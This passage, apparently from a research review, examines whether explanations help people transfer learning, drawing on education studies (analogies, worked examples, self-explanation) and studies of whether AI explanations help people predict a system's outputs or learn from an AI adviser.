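Comparing the stories tripled the share of students who solved the problem unprompted, but did not change the total share who had solved it after the hint. The comparison seems to have helped people notice that the solution applied, since most could use it once told, whether or not they had compared the stories. After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, unprompted solutions fell to the level expected without any story, and waiting a week lowered them little further. Catrambone and Holyoak concluded that the change of context was a bigger obstacle than the passage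 of time. Needham and Begg (1991) describe an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg that found no spontaneous transfer when a new experimenter presented the problem in a different ink and typeface.

The last row of the table shows that people can overcome this with a lot of help. Students answered detailed questions about the goal, obstacle and method in each story, studied model answers, and worked with a third example. The researchers also reworded the ray problem to say that the rays had to reach the tumour "all at once", a feature the stories share. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of guidance, 53% solved the reworded problem unprompted, but only 18% solved the original. With fewer than 20 students in each group, that difference could partly be chance. Still, much of the lesson's apparent benefit may have come from the rewording.

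### Studying solutions instead of solving problems

The ray problem depends on a single insight, but school mathematics more often requires students to learn a procedure with several steps. Teachers have traditionally had them practise such procedures by solving problems. Beginners often learn more when they spend some of that time studying worked examples, which are problems shown with their solutions, a finding known as the worked-example effect.

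*Student Learning* (Lee and Anderson, 2013), a review of research on how much guidance students need, describes a typical experiment by Carroll. High school students learned to turn phrases such as "five less than a number" into expressions such as x − 5. After the same introduction, one group solved 24 problems. The other group received the problems in pairs, with the first of each pair already solved, and solved only the second. The group given solved examples finished sooner and needed less help from the teacher. It also made fewer errors on immediate and delayed tests, on both familiar and transfer problems. This is fairly strong evidence because the comparison group did ordinary practice.

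Cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller, attributes the effect to working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. Suppose a beginner has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. She may compare her equation with the one she wants, try an operation, and check whether it brought her closer. Meanwhile she has to keep track of the goal, the current equation and the moves she has tried. She may reach the answer and still not remember how. If she instead reads that the solution is to multiply both sides by c and then subtract b, she has more attention left for the general pattern of undoing the outermost operation first. Psychologists call such a pattern a schema, and someone who has learned it can recognise other equations that can be solved with the same moves.

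Lee and Anderson describe some support for this account in a study by Tuovinen and Sweller, who taught college students to use a database program. Among students with little previous experience, those who explored the program on their own reported more mental effort and learned less than those given worked examples. More experienced students showed no such difference. However, effort ratings measure what happens in working memory only indirectly. Zhu and Simon found that students learned to factor algebraic expressions equally well from examples and from problems, when they could check their answers and the problems came in an order that prevented much trial and error. This suggests that the overload in ordinary practice comes from aimless searching, and that solving problems does no harm when students can avoid it.

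The early evidence on transfer was mixed. In Sweller and Cooper's 1985 algebra experiments, studying examples made students faster and more accurate on later problems, but only on those with the same structure as the examples. Two years later, Cooper and Sweller found benefits on different problems among students who had studied for longer. They argued that people first learn to recognise a type of problem and only later become fluent enough with the individual rules to recombine them. A short study phase might therefore not produce transfer to different problems, even when a longer one would.

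Varied examples can help too. In 1994 Paas and van Merriënboer taught trainees the geometry needed to program computer-controlled machine tools. Some trainees studied worked examples, while others tried each problem before seeing its solution. Within each group, some received very similar problems and others received a varied set. The trainees who studied examples did better on the transfer test, with less study time and effort, and benefited most from variety. This fits cognitive load theory, since finding what different problems have in common takes attention, and trainees struggling to solve each one have little left.

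Worked examples have a fairly large benefit in mathematics, on average. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found an average effect size of 0.48 across 181 effects from 55 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 68th percentile. Worked examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it. Correct examples alone worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture.

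That 0.48, however, is an average over measures of mathematics performance, not a transfer effect. Those measures can include problems almost identical to the examples as well as more distant ones, and the average doesn't show how the benefit divides between them. Judging by the algebra experiments, the benefit on more distant problems could be much smaller. The figure is therefore evidence mainly about learning to solve similar problems, which limits its use for predicting how well an AI system's step-by-step solutions will transfer.

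### Explaining the steps to oneself

Two students can read the same worked example and learn very different amounts. In 1989, Chi and colleagues asked students to think aloud while studying examples, then compared those who later solved many problems with those who solved few. The successful students had explained more to themselves and noticed their own misunderstandings more often. But Lee and Anderson point out that these students had also studied for longer, which might account for their success.

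Renkl later held study time constant and still found differences. Some of the better learners related each step to its purpose and the principle behind it. Others predicted the next step and then checked it. People who read passively, or who skimmed many examples, did worse. But the learners who predicted steps already knew more, so the study doesn't establish that self-explanation caused the better scores. It also doesn't show what happens when a teacher or program prompts people to explain who wouldn't have done so on their own.

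In experiments, learners prompted to explain scored higher than learners who weren't, with an average effect size of 0.55 across 69 effects from 64 research reports. The learners read texts, solved problems or studied examples. In mathematics, the benefits are small to moderate and extend to how well students transfer procedures to new problems, at least on tests right after the lesson. There is much less evidence that these benefits last or occur reliably in ordinary classrooms. Extra study time doesn't seem to cause the benefit, which is about the same whether or not researchers equalise study time.

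In a classroom study, Aleven and Koedinger added prompts to a computer tutor for geometry. For each step, students typed the name of the principle that justified it, and the program told them whether they were right. These students showed greater understanding and better transfer than students who solved problems in the same tutor without explaining. Restricting the explanations this way may be part of why the prompts worked, since prompts to explain in mathematics have larger immediate effects when learners get training or a structure for their answers.

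Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples with self-explanation prompts brought a smaller benefit than worked examples without them. This doesn't mean that examples with prompts were worse than ordinary practice, because the comparison was between two ways of using examples. But it still seems to contradict the earlier findings. If prompts generally help by about half a standard deviation, one would expect adding them to raise the benefit.

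One possible reason is that explaining takes time and attention. In a 20-minute lesson, a student who spends two minutes on each example could study ten, but only five if each example came with a prompt that took another two minutes. On a test of a procedure, the five missing examples might matter more than a deeper understanding of the rest. This is plausible where lesson time is fixed, but it fits poorly with the finding that equalising study time makes little difference to the effect of prompts.

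Another possibility is that many learners produce poor explanations. Someone who has barely followed a step can't say much about why it works, and an incorrect answer without feedback may reinforce a mistake. The larger effects of structured prompts support this idea. It would also explain why Aleven and Koedinger's students, who received feedback on every answer, benefited while others didn't.

The analysis sorted existing studies by whether they used prompts rather than assigning prompts at random, so the studies may also have differed in other ways. For example, researchers who use incorrect examples often ask students to explain the error, and incorrect examples had smaller effects, which could make the prompts look harmful. The experiments behind the average of 0.55 are better evidence of what prompts do, because they compare people who received prompts with people who didn't. But they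 cover much more than mathematics examples, so both results could be right. For now, there is a reasonable case for structured prompts with feedback, but not for adding "explain this step" to every worked example.

### Explanations from a teacher or a text

People usually receive an AI explanation instead of producing it, so the closest match in education research is the instructional explanation, which a teacher, textbook or program supplies. Across 21 experiments, adding instructional explanations to worked examples had minimal benefit overall. They helped more with understanding concepts than with carrying out procedures, and they weren't necessarily better than other support, such as prompts to self-explain.

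In these experiments, both groups typically had the worked example, and only one had the added commentary. In the screening problem from earlier, both groups would read the count of 1,000 imagined people, and one would also read why false positives outnumber true ones. A small difference between the groups would mean that the extra sentence added little to the count, not that the count taught nothing. For an AI system that shows its full working, the evidence on worked examples applies to the working, and the evidence on instructional explanations applies to the commentary around it.

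The commentary may add little because a good worked example already contains most of what a learner needs. In several of the 21 experiments, learners had already received an introduction to the topic or its principles, so some of the commentary would have repeated what they knew. A test of procedures would also miss some of the benefit, since commentary mostly gives reasons.

Supplied explanations can also replace thinking that learners would have done themselves. Schworm and Renkl found that learners explained less to themselves when a computer program offered explanations. In an experiment by Hausmann and VanLehn, students who explained worked examples themselves learned more than students who paraphrased explanations they were given. Paraphrasing takes effort too, so the advantage probably came from working out the content. This result should most worry designers of AI explanations, because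 a fluent and complete explanation leaves the reader little to work out.

However, a clear explanation from someone else can be more useful than a muddled one of one's own. In one of the 1980 experiments, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem before the ray problem. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 41% went on to solve the ray problem, compared with 76% of students in a separate experiment who read the finished story. All the students had a hint to use the earlier problem and could look back at it. The students' own solutions were often buried among other ideas, and some left out the crucial point that the groups of soldiers attack at the same time.

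Researchers have long disagreed about whether students should learn a method from a teacher or discover it. Lee and Anderson describe a 1967 experiment with cryptograms in which students who had to discover the rules did better on problems that required new rules than students who had learned the rules first. McDaniel and Schlager found that discovery helped when a transfer problem called for a new strategy, but not when people could apply the one they had learned. These results suggest that a test on problems similar to those already studied will tend to favour telling people the method.

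But Klahr and Nigam found a different result when they taught children to design fair experiments, in which only one factor changes at a time. Far more children mastered this from direct instruction than from exploring. When the children later evaluated science fair projects, those who had mastered the method did equally well whether they had been taught it or had discovered it. This is impressive for the taught children, because the few who discovered the method were probably unusually able. In a similar study, Dean and Kuhn also found that instruction had an immediate advantage, but it had disappeared by the eleventh week among children who had no further practice. In that study, continued practice mattered more for keeping the skill than the initial explanation did.

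The form of an explanation also matters. Reed and Bolstad taught students to write equations for word problems about people working together. Students learned more from examples than from written procedures, and they learned most from both together. For the screening problem, this result would favour explanation B, or a version of it with A's recipe at the end.

A reader could spend the time an explanation takes on something else, such as testing herself on what she has just read. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined 192 effects from 122 experiments that compared practice tests with further exposure to the same material. Practice tests improved transfer by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). The benefit was large for questions that required applying or inferring something, but among the weakest for problems involving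 worked examples. When Pan and Rickard corrected for possible inflation from journals' preference for positive results, the estimates often predicted no transfer at all without favourable conditions, such as good performance on the practice test. Practice is therefore a stronger comparator for some lessons than for others.

### When help for beginners hinders others

Kalyuga and colleagues trained apprentices from manufacturing companies to program the controllers of relay circuits. Some alternated between worked examples and problems, and others only solved problems. The apprentices with examples did better early on, but by the end of training the problem-solving group did better. This is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping, or even hinders them, as they learn more.

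According to cognitive load theory, beginners need the steps because they have no schema to supply them. Readers who have the schema must still read the steps and match them to what they already know, which takes attention away from anything new and loses them a chance to practise. The clinic doctor who can already work out what a positive test means would gain little from reading the count of 1,000 people again, and might learn more from the reversed question about how common the disease would have to be.

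One remedy is to remove the help gradually. Renkl and colleagues gave learners a complete example, then examples with more and more steps missing, and finally a whole problem. This improved near transfer compared with ordinary pairs of examples and problems. Salden and colleagues used a geometry tutor that estimated each student's mastery of each theorem and removed the corresponding steps when the student seemed ready. These students did better on delayed tests than students whose steps were removed on a fixed schedule, or who only solved problems with the tutor's help. Because the adaptive tutor gave each student different help, its score reflects how it chose explanations and can't be assigned to any single text.

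Learners who know more sometimes benefit more from an explanation. In the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, an expert's short explanations helped only the people who had started out stronger, perhaps because weaker learners couldn't fill in what was missing. Which group benefits more depends on the explanation, since a full one may be redundant for an expert and a terse one may be useless to a beginner.

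Which explanation works better also depends on the test. Shute taught the basic principles of electricity with two versions of a computer program. Both named the relevant variables, but one also told learners how they were related, while the other left learners to work that out. Neither version was better on average, but the average hid differences between learners. On factual and conceptual knowledge, high-ability learners did better when they worked out the rule, and low-ability learners did better when they were told it. On procedural skill, high-ability learners did better when they were told the rule, and low-ability learners did poorly with both versions.

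A transfer score therefore depends on the learner and the test as well as the explanation. Suppose an explanation raises beginners' scores by 12 points and lowers advanced learners' scores by 4. The average effect is a gain of 8 points in a trial where three quarters of the participants are beginners, but zero in a trial with the same explanation and test where only a quarter are. A developer who ranks explanations by the first trial would choose this one for everybody, including advanced learners, whose scores it lowers.

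Researchers can look for such reversals by letting the effect of each explanation vary with the baseline score. In the statistical model from the previous section, this means adding a term that multiplies explanation by baseline score. Estimating that term requires many more participants. If half the participants are beginners and half are advanced, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' effects is twice the uncertainty in the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many participants. A team that can't recruit that many people could study only the kind of learner it wants to help and limit its conclusions to that group.

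## Do explanations help people predict an AI system on new cases?

The students in the education experiments were learning to do a task. An explanation can also teach people how an AI system behaves. The clinic doctor, for example, noticed from an explanation that the system started from the same 1% for every patient. Researchers test for this knowledge by asking people who have seen explanations of a system to predict its outputs on other inputs. How well people can do this is called the system's simulatability.

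### Two kinds of prediction test

In a forward simulation test, the doctor might study 16 past patients, each with the system's verdict of high or low risk and an explanation of that verdict. The researchers then take these away and ask her to predict the system's verdict for new patients, even where she thinks it would be wrong. This is a transfer test because the patients are new and she no longer has the explanations.

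In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, people see an explanation of the case they are predicting, which can reveal the answer. If the explanation lists how much each fact added to the patient's risk and ends with a total of 74%, the doctor only has to read the total. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without seeing the AI's classification. This stops people from copying the classification, but a test is unassisted only if the explanations are withheld too.

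In a counterfactual simulation test, the doctor sees a patient's case with the system's verdict and explanation, then predicts the verdict for an altered version of the case. For example, the altered patient might have a family history of the disease. The explanation usually stays on the screen. It doesn't contain the answer for the altered case, so the doctor has to reason from it, but her score still measures assisted performance on a new problem. The test would measure transfer if the researchers removed the explanation before she made her prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) instead uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which people change the facts themselves.

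For either test, researchers can choose cases so that the system is wrong on half of them. This keeps people from scoring well just because they can do the task themselves.

### Early results on text and personal records

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the first user tests that isolated how explanations affect people's ability to predict a model's output. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The tests used two models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

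Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that most influenced an output, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule, such as that the output is very likely whenever a certain word is present. A prototype explanation shows a similar example that the model relies on, and a decision boundary explanation shows a series of small edits that would flip the output. The fifth kind combines the other four.

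In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its output on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output on altered inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the original inputs in view. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed between the two rounds. The first two columns combine both models, and the last two combine both tests.

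| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on personal records (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (about 1 to 18). With so many comparisons, both results are tentative. In the forward test, the one that measures transfer, no method clearly helped. But the intervals there extended 9 to 12 points either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

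The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. In the counterfactual test, students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points. This result doesn't support using ratings to estimate accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

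One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. In the altered sentence, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new one. The model's output switched to negative, and only seven of 13 students who had seen one of the explanations predicted the switch.

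The forward test also relied on memory, and some students said they struggled to retain what they had learned from the examples. Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so students might have improved just from seeing the examples again and trying a second time. If so, the explanations helped even less than the table suggests, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

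### Where image explanations helped and where they failed

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the order problem by giving each person only one kind of explanation. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six methods of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. They could look back at stored images during the test, so the test depended less on memory than Hase and Bansal's did.

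One comparison group saw only the images and outputs. Another saw highlights of whatever was visually conspicuous, computed without any reference to the classifier. This second group shows whether highlights help merely by making people look harder. Colin and colleagues scored each method by its utility, defined after K training images as

Utility-K = accuracy of people trained with explanations ÷ accuracy of people trained without them

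A utility of 1 means the explanations added nothing. Each group had about 30 people for each of three sets of images.

The first set contained images of huskies and wolves, which the classifier told apart by the background, such as snow or grass, not the animal. It was wrong on half of the images shown. People trained without explanations correctly predicted about 62% of its outputs over the three rounds. With Grad-CAM, the most useful method here, people predicted about 82%, a utility of 1.34. Two other methods also brought significant gains. The highlights that ignored the classifier had a utility of 0.95, so extra attention can't account for the benefit.

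The second set contained leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to distinguish. Three methods helped significantly, with utilities of 1.11 to 1.13. Saliency, a simple method, tied for best on leaves, although it had been one of the worst on huskies. These gains are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't control for knowledge of the task, as they did with the other images. Someone who learned from the highlights how to identify the leaves would also have predicted the classifier better.

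The third set contained images of kit foxes and red foxes, and the classifier was again wrong on half of them. No method helped. Grad-CAM had a utility of 0.90, and the best score was 1.00.

Colin and colleagues suggest that highlights show people where to look but not what to look for. Highlighting the snow behind a husky is enough, because people can see that it is snow. But if the highlights fall on the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to the ears' length, width or colour. The researchers found that the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the highlights were. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pattern comes from only three sets of images, which also differed in other ways.

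They also checked whether a common measure of faithfulness could have identified the useful methods. This measure removes the pixels that a method ranks as most important and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. The methods that scored best on it were among the least useful to people. An accurate map of influential pixels can still be too complicated for a person to turn into a rule.

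### Explanations in words

When a language model gives a general reason for its answer, people can use that reason to predict its answers to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model's other answers are consistent with the reason it gave. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there.

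For each explanation, a language model wrote ten follow-up questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Researchers then compared these expected answers with the model's actual ones. Let C* be the set of follow-ups for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) the answer that people infer for follow-up x′, and o(x′) the model's real answer. The simulation precision of the explanation is

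precision = (number of x′ in C* for which h(x′) = o(x′)) ÷ (number of questions in C*)

Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, and people can use that explanation to infer the model's answers to eight of ten follow-up questions. Precision is calculated only on those eight, so if the model answers six of them as expected, precision is 75%.

An explanation could achieve high precision by covering only a few nearly identical questions, so Chen and colleagues also define simulation generality:

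generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

One measure of similarity is the share of words that appear in both questions, excluding very common words. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so generality for this pair is 0.67. Adding "Could a robin cross a river by air?", which shares no words with the others, raises it to 0.89. New wording can therefore raise generality even when the underlying question is the same.

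On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision measured with human judges was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer. It also had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how convincing people found the explanations.

These percentages don't measure how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The two models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person who expected right answers might have predicted many of the follow-up answers without the explanations. Precision is better understood as a measure of whether a model's follow-up answers are consistent with its stated reasons.

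Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, supplied the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Their 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 follow-up questions, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference in accuracy. The study therefore offers little evidence that the explanations helped people predict GPT-4's answers, although they made people much more confident in their predictions.

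The result also depended on the kind of follow-up question. When a follow-up added background facts to the original question, reading the explanation raised people's accuracy from 76% to 82%. On follow-ups written by language models, the explanation hardly changed accuracy. When a follow-up reversed an assumption, such as by asking what would happen if a country had a president instead of a king, people got 36% right without the explanation and 40% with it. Both scores are below the 50% or so that people would have gotten by guessing.

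Participants' written reasons suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up, and remained unsure when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. In some cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. The explanation stayed in view, so even the successes don't show that participants could predict the system's behavior without it. The explanations also came from a model that was nearly three years old by then, so people might do better or worse with explanations from current models.

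### Carrying understanding over to a related system

People increasingly use several AI systems that do similar work. A nurse who has learned how a system predicts diabetes may assume that another one predicts heart disease in the same way. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tested whether an explanation can help people adapt what they know about the first system to the second. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

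Their explanations approximate each system by a weighted sum, in which every fact about a patient has a weight that raises or lowers the predicted risk. If w₁ is the list of weights for the first system and w₂ the list for the second, the explanation relates them by

w₂ = A w₁ + b

When the two systems use the same facts to predict different diseases, b is zero and A multiplies each weight by a separate number. In one example, people who know the diabetes weights learn that body mass index matters about as much for heart disease and that age matters 1.6 times as much. The weight for average blood sugar is about a fifth as large and has the opposite sign. The method favours solutions in which most multipliers are 1, so that people have few changes to remember.

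In the main experiment, 400 people worked with a pair of systems that predicted either the two diseases or two kinds of air pollution. Everyone received explanations of the first system. For the second, they received no explanation, the first system's explanation again, a separate explanation, or one that described how the weights changed. In each trial, people first estimated the output with the weights hidden, then saw the explanation and revised their estimate, and finally saw the right answer.

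People who received explanations linking the two systems estimated the second system's outputs most accurately and better understood how its weights differed from the first system's. In a smaller preliminary study, people without an explanation of the second system tended to reuse the first system's weights.

A second experiment, with 222 people, used pairs of systems that made the same prediction from partly different facts. For example, one health system used body mass index and high blood pressure, while the other used height and weight. The advantage was less consistent in this experiment. On health risk, the linked explanations were no better than separate ones at helping people predict the new system. In a preliminary study, a nursing student and a public administration student couldn't understand the grid that showed how the facts corresponded.

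This is encouraging evidence that people can adapt their understanding of one system to another, but it doesn't clearly establish a transfer effect. The main analysis combined estimates made with the weights hidden and estimates made with the explanation showing. It also scored people on how well they predicted the weighted sum, which only approximates the AI system. Everything took place in one session of about 70 minutes, so the experiments didn't measure how long the understanding lasts.

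### When a language model makes the predictions

Several recent studies replace the human predictor with a language model, which is cheaper but may use explanations differently from people. Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to both people and two language models. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points, the stronger model's by about 15, and the weaker model's by about 30. On questions answered by both, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

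*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model to compare forms of explanation. Three smaller models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to 1,204 follow-ups about the same passages. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, but naming single words did almost nothing. Justifications that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points, and rewriting the most influential evidence in smoother prose didn't make it more useful.

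However, much of the benefit came from information about the passage. GPT-5-mini still predicted a model's answers much better when it received a different model's step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning from the model Llama improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which the follow-up asked about. That fact would help anyone predict any model that reads carefully. Researchers who want to measure people's knowledge of a particular system could run the same check by giving some participants another system's explanations.

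Other results with language models conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions by 4 to 11 points. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), such explanations did not help at first. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident claims about what would change the answer were often wrong. The results may differ because the two studies used different tasks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation.

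### Is predicting the system an artificial task?

Most people who use an AI system want to make a good decision, and they don't have to predict its output to do so. A test of prediction may therefore reward explanations that don't help them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using a simulated AI that judged with 75% accuracy whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage.

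The AI's explanations either showed four plates of food that it classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw photographs of meals with their true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Explanations stayed in view in both experiments.

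| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Own decisions: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The most important difference was that the similar plates helped people catch the AI's mistakes, and the prediction task did not reveal it. People's preferences also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and found the same main results.

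They think the tasks differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, whereas people making their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The list of ingredients took more thought, so people may have been more inclined to skip it. A small study offers some support. Eleven people thought aloud while making their own decisions, which presumably made them attend to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task.

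This is a serious objection to choosing explanations for a decision aid by how well people predict the AI while reading them. It applies less directly to forward simulation as a transfer test, because people in the nutrition experiments never had to use what they had learned after the explanations were gone. Someone who already knows how a system tends to fail doesn't have to read an explanation when making a decision, so skipping it can't harm her. But none of these studies tested whether people with that knowledge make better decisions.

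For some purposes, predicting the system is the task itself. A hospital considering the clinic's system needs to predict which of its own patients the system will misjudge, before it has any outputs to explain. Someone who has learned that the animal classifier responds to snow can predict that it will fail on huskies photographed in winter. Chen and colleagues argue that such knowledge helps people decide where to deploy a system and avoid trusting it too much, but they acknowledge that they didn't test whether better predictions improve results in uses such as finding a model's faults.

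If the purpose is to anticipate failures, the mix of test cases matters a lot. Suppose the clinic's system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and two doctors know the correct verdict for all of them. The first doctor always expects the system to be right. The second has learned roughly where the system fails, and correctly predicts its verdict for 80% of the patients it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. On all 1,000 patients, the first doctor scores 90% and the second scores 80%. On a test where the system gets half the patients wrong, the first scores 50% and the second still scores 80%.

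The first doctor predicts none of the system's 100 errors. The second predicts 80 of them, but also expects errors in 180 cases where the system is right. Her predictions are more useful if missing an error is much more harmful than checking unnecessarily, as it may be with cancer. A single accuracy score combines these two kinds of mistake, so researchers should report people's predictions separately for the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

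## Do people pick up a skill from an AI adviser's explanations?

A doctor who uses a diagnostic system every day may read hundreds of its explanations without studying any of them. If she remembers some of what she reads, she should get better at diagnosing patients on her own. Psychologists call this incidental learning, or learning as a by-product of doing something else. This benefit of AI advice would take little extra effort, since the explanations are already on the screen.

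### Taking away the recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested for incidental learning with questions about food. Participants chose which of two meals had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions spread through the session. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some kind of help or feedback, and the third, a test of near transfer, measured whether they had learned anything.

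A simulated AI called the Meal Assistant provided the help. It was always right, although people were told only that it was right most of the time. Two comparison conditions had no AI. In both, people answered and then found out whether they were right, and in one they also read the same short explanation that the AI gave. Within an experiment, everyone went through all three conditions, with different facts in each.

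Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

change = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone whose score rises from 50% to 75% has closed half the gap to a perfect score, so her change is 0.5. If her score falls, the drop is divided by her first score instead of by that gap. The table shows the average changes in three experiments, which had 251, 268 and 221 participants.

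| What the AI provided | Change while helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after people had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In the first experiment, people chose better while they had the AI's recommendation and explanation, but afterwards they did no better than people who had only found out whether they were right. The wording of the explanation was not the cause, because people learned significantly more from the same sentence about avocados when they read it as feedback.

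In the second experiment, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Gajos and Mamykina expected this to make them think harder about the explanation, but the participants again didn't learn.

In the third, the AI gave only the explanation. People told that avocados are a significant source of fat, for example, still had to look for the avocado before they could use that fact to choose a meal. This time, people learned significantly more than from right-or-wrong feedback, and about as much as from feedback with an explanation. They also made better choices while they had the help. The results replicated with new participants, with similar effect sizes, though the paper gives the number of new participants as 270 in some places and 300 in another.

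Like the researchers who had people judge the fat content of meals, Gajos and Mamykina think that people who receive a recommendation can skip the reasons for it. They point to a study of navigation aids by Dey and colleagues, in which people learned more about a route from a map showing their location than from the same map with arrows telling them where to turn, though both maps guided them equally well. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87% of participants missed an attention test hidden inside an AI explanation. This is weak evidence that people skip explanations, because the researchers concluded that they had hidden the test too well, and it appeared in the easiest question, where the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already given.

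Skipping doesn't fully account for the result of the second experiment, where people answered and then read an explanation, as in the feedback condition, but learned only about a third as much. One possible reason is that people could be certain from the feedback whether they were right, while the AI's advice might have been wrong and they were free to ignore it. People may also pay less attention to an explanation when they think it comes from a machine. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

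The case for removing the recommendation has other weaknesses. No experiment included both the explanation-only condition and the one with a recommendation, so the comparison between them relies on how each did against the same two baselines. This is fairly safe because the baselines were similar each time. But the screen also had green arrows that pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two, which may have drawn more attention to the explanation. The typical session lasted about six minutes, so the experiments don't show whether people remembered the facts the next day. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from explanations alone (0.39) than people who don't (0.26).

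People can also learn the mistakes that real advisers make. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees received advice from a systematically biased AI. The trainees reproduced the bias in later decisions without the AI, but did slightly better on cases where it had been correct. The experiment concerned advice and not explanations, but it is a good reason for any unassisted test to include cases the adviser is known to get wrong.

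### Anticipating the reader's mistake

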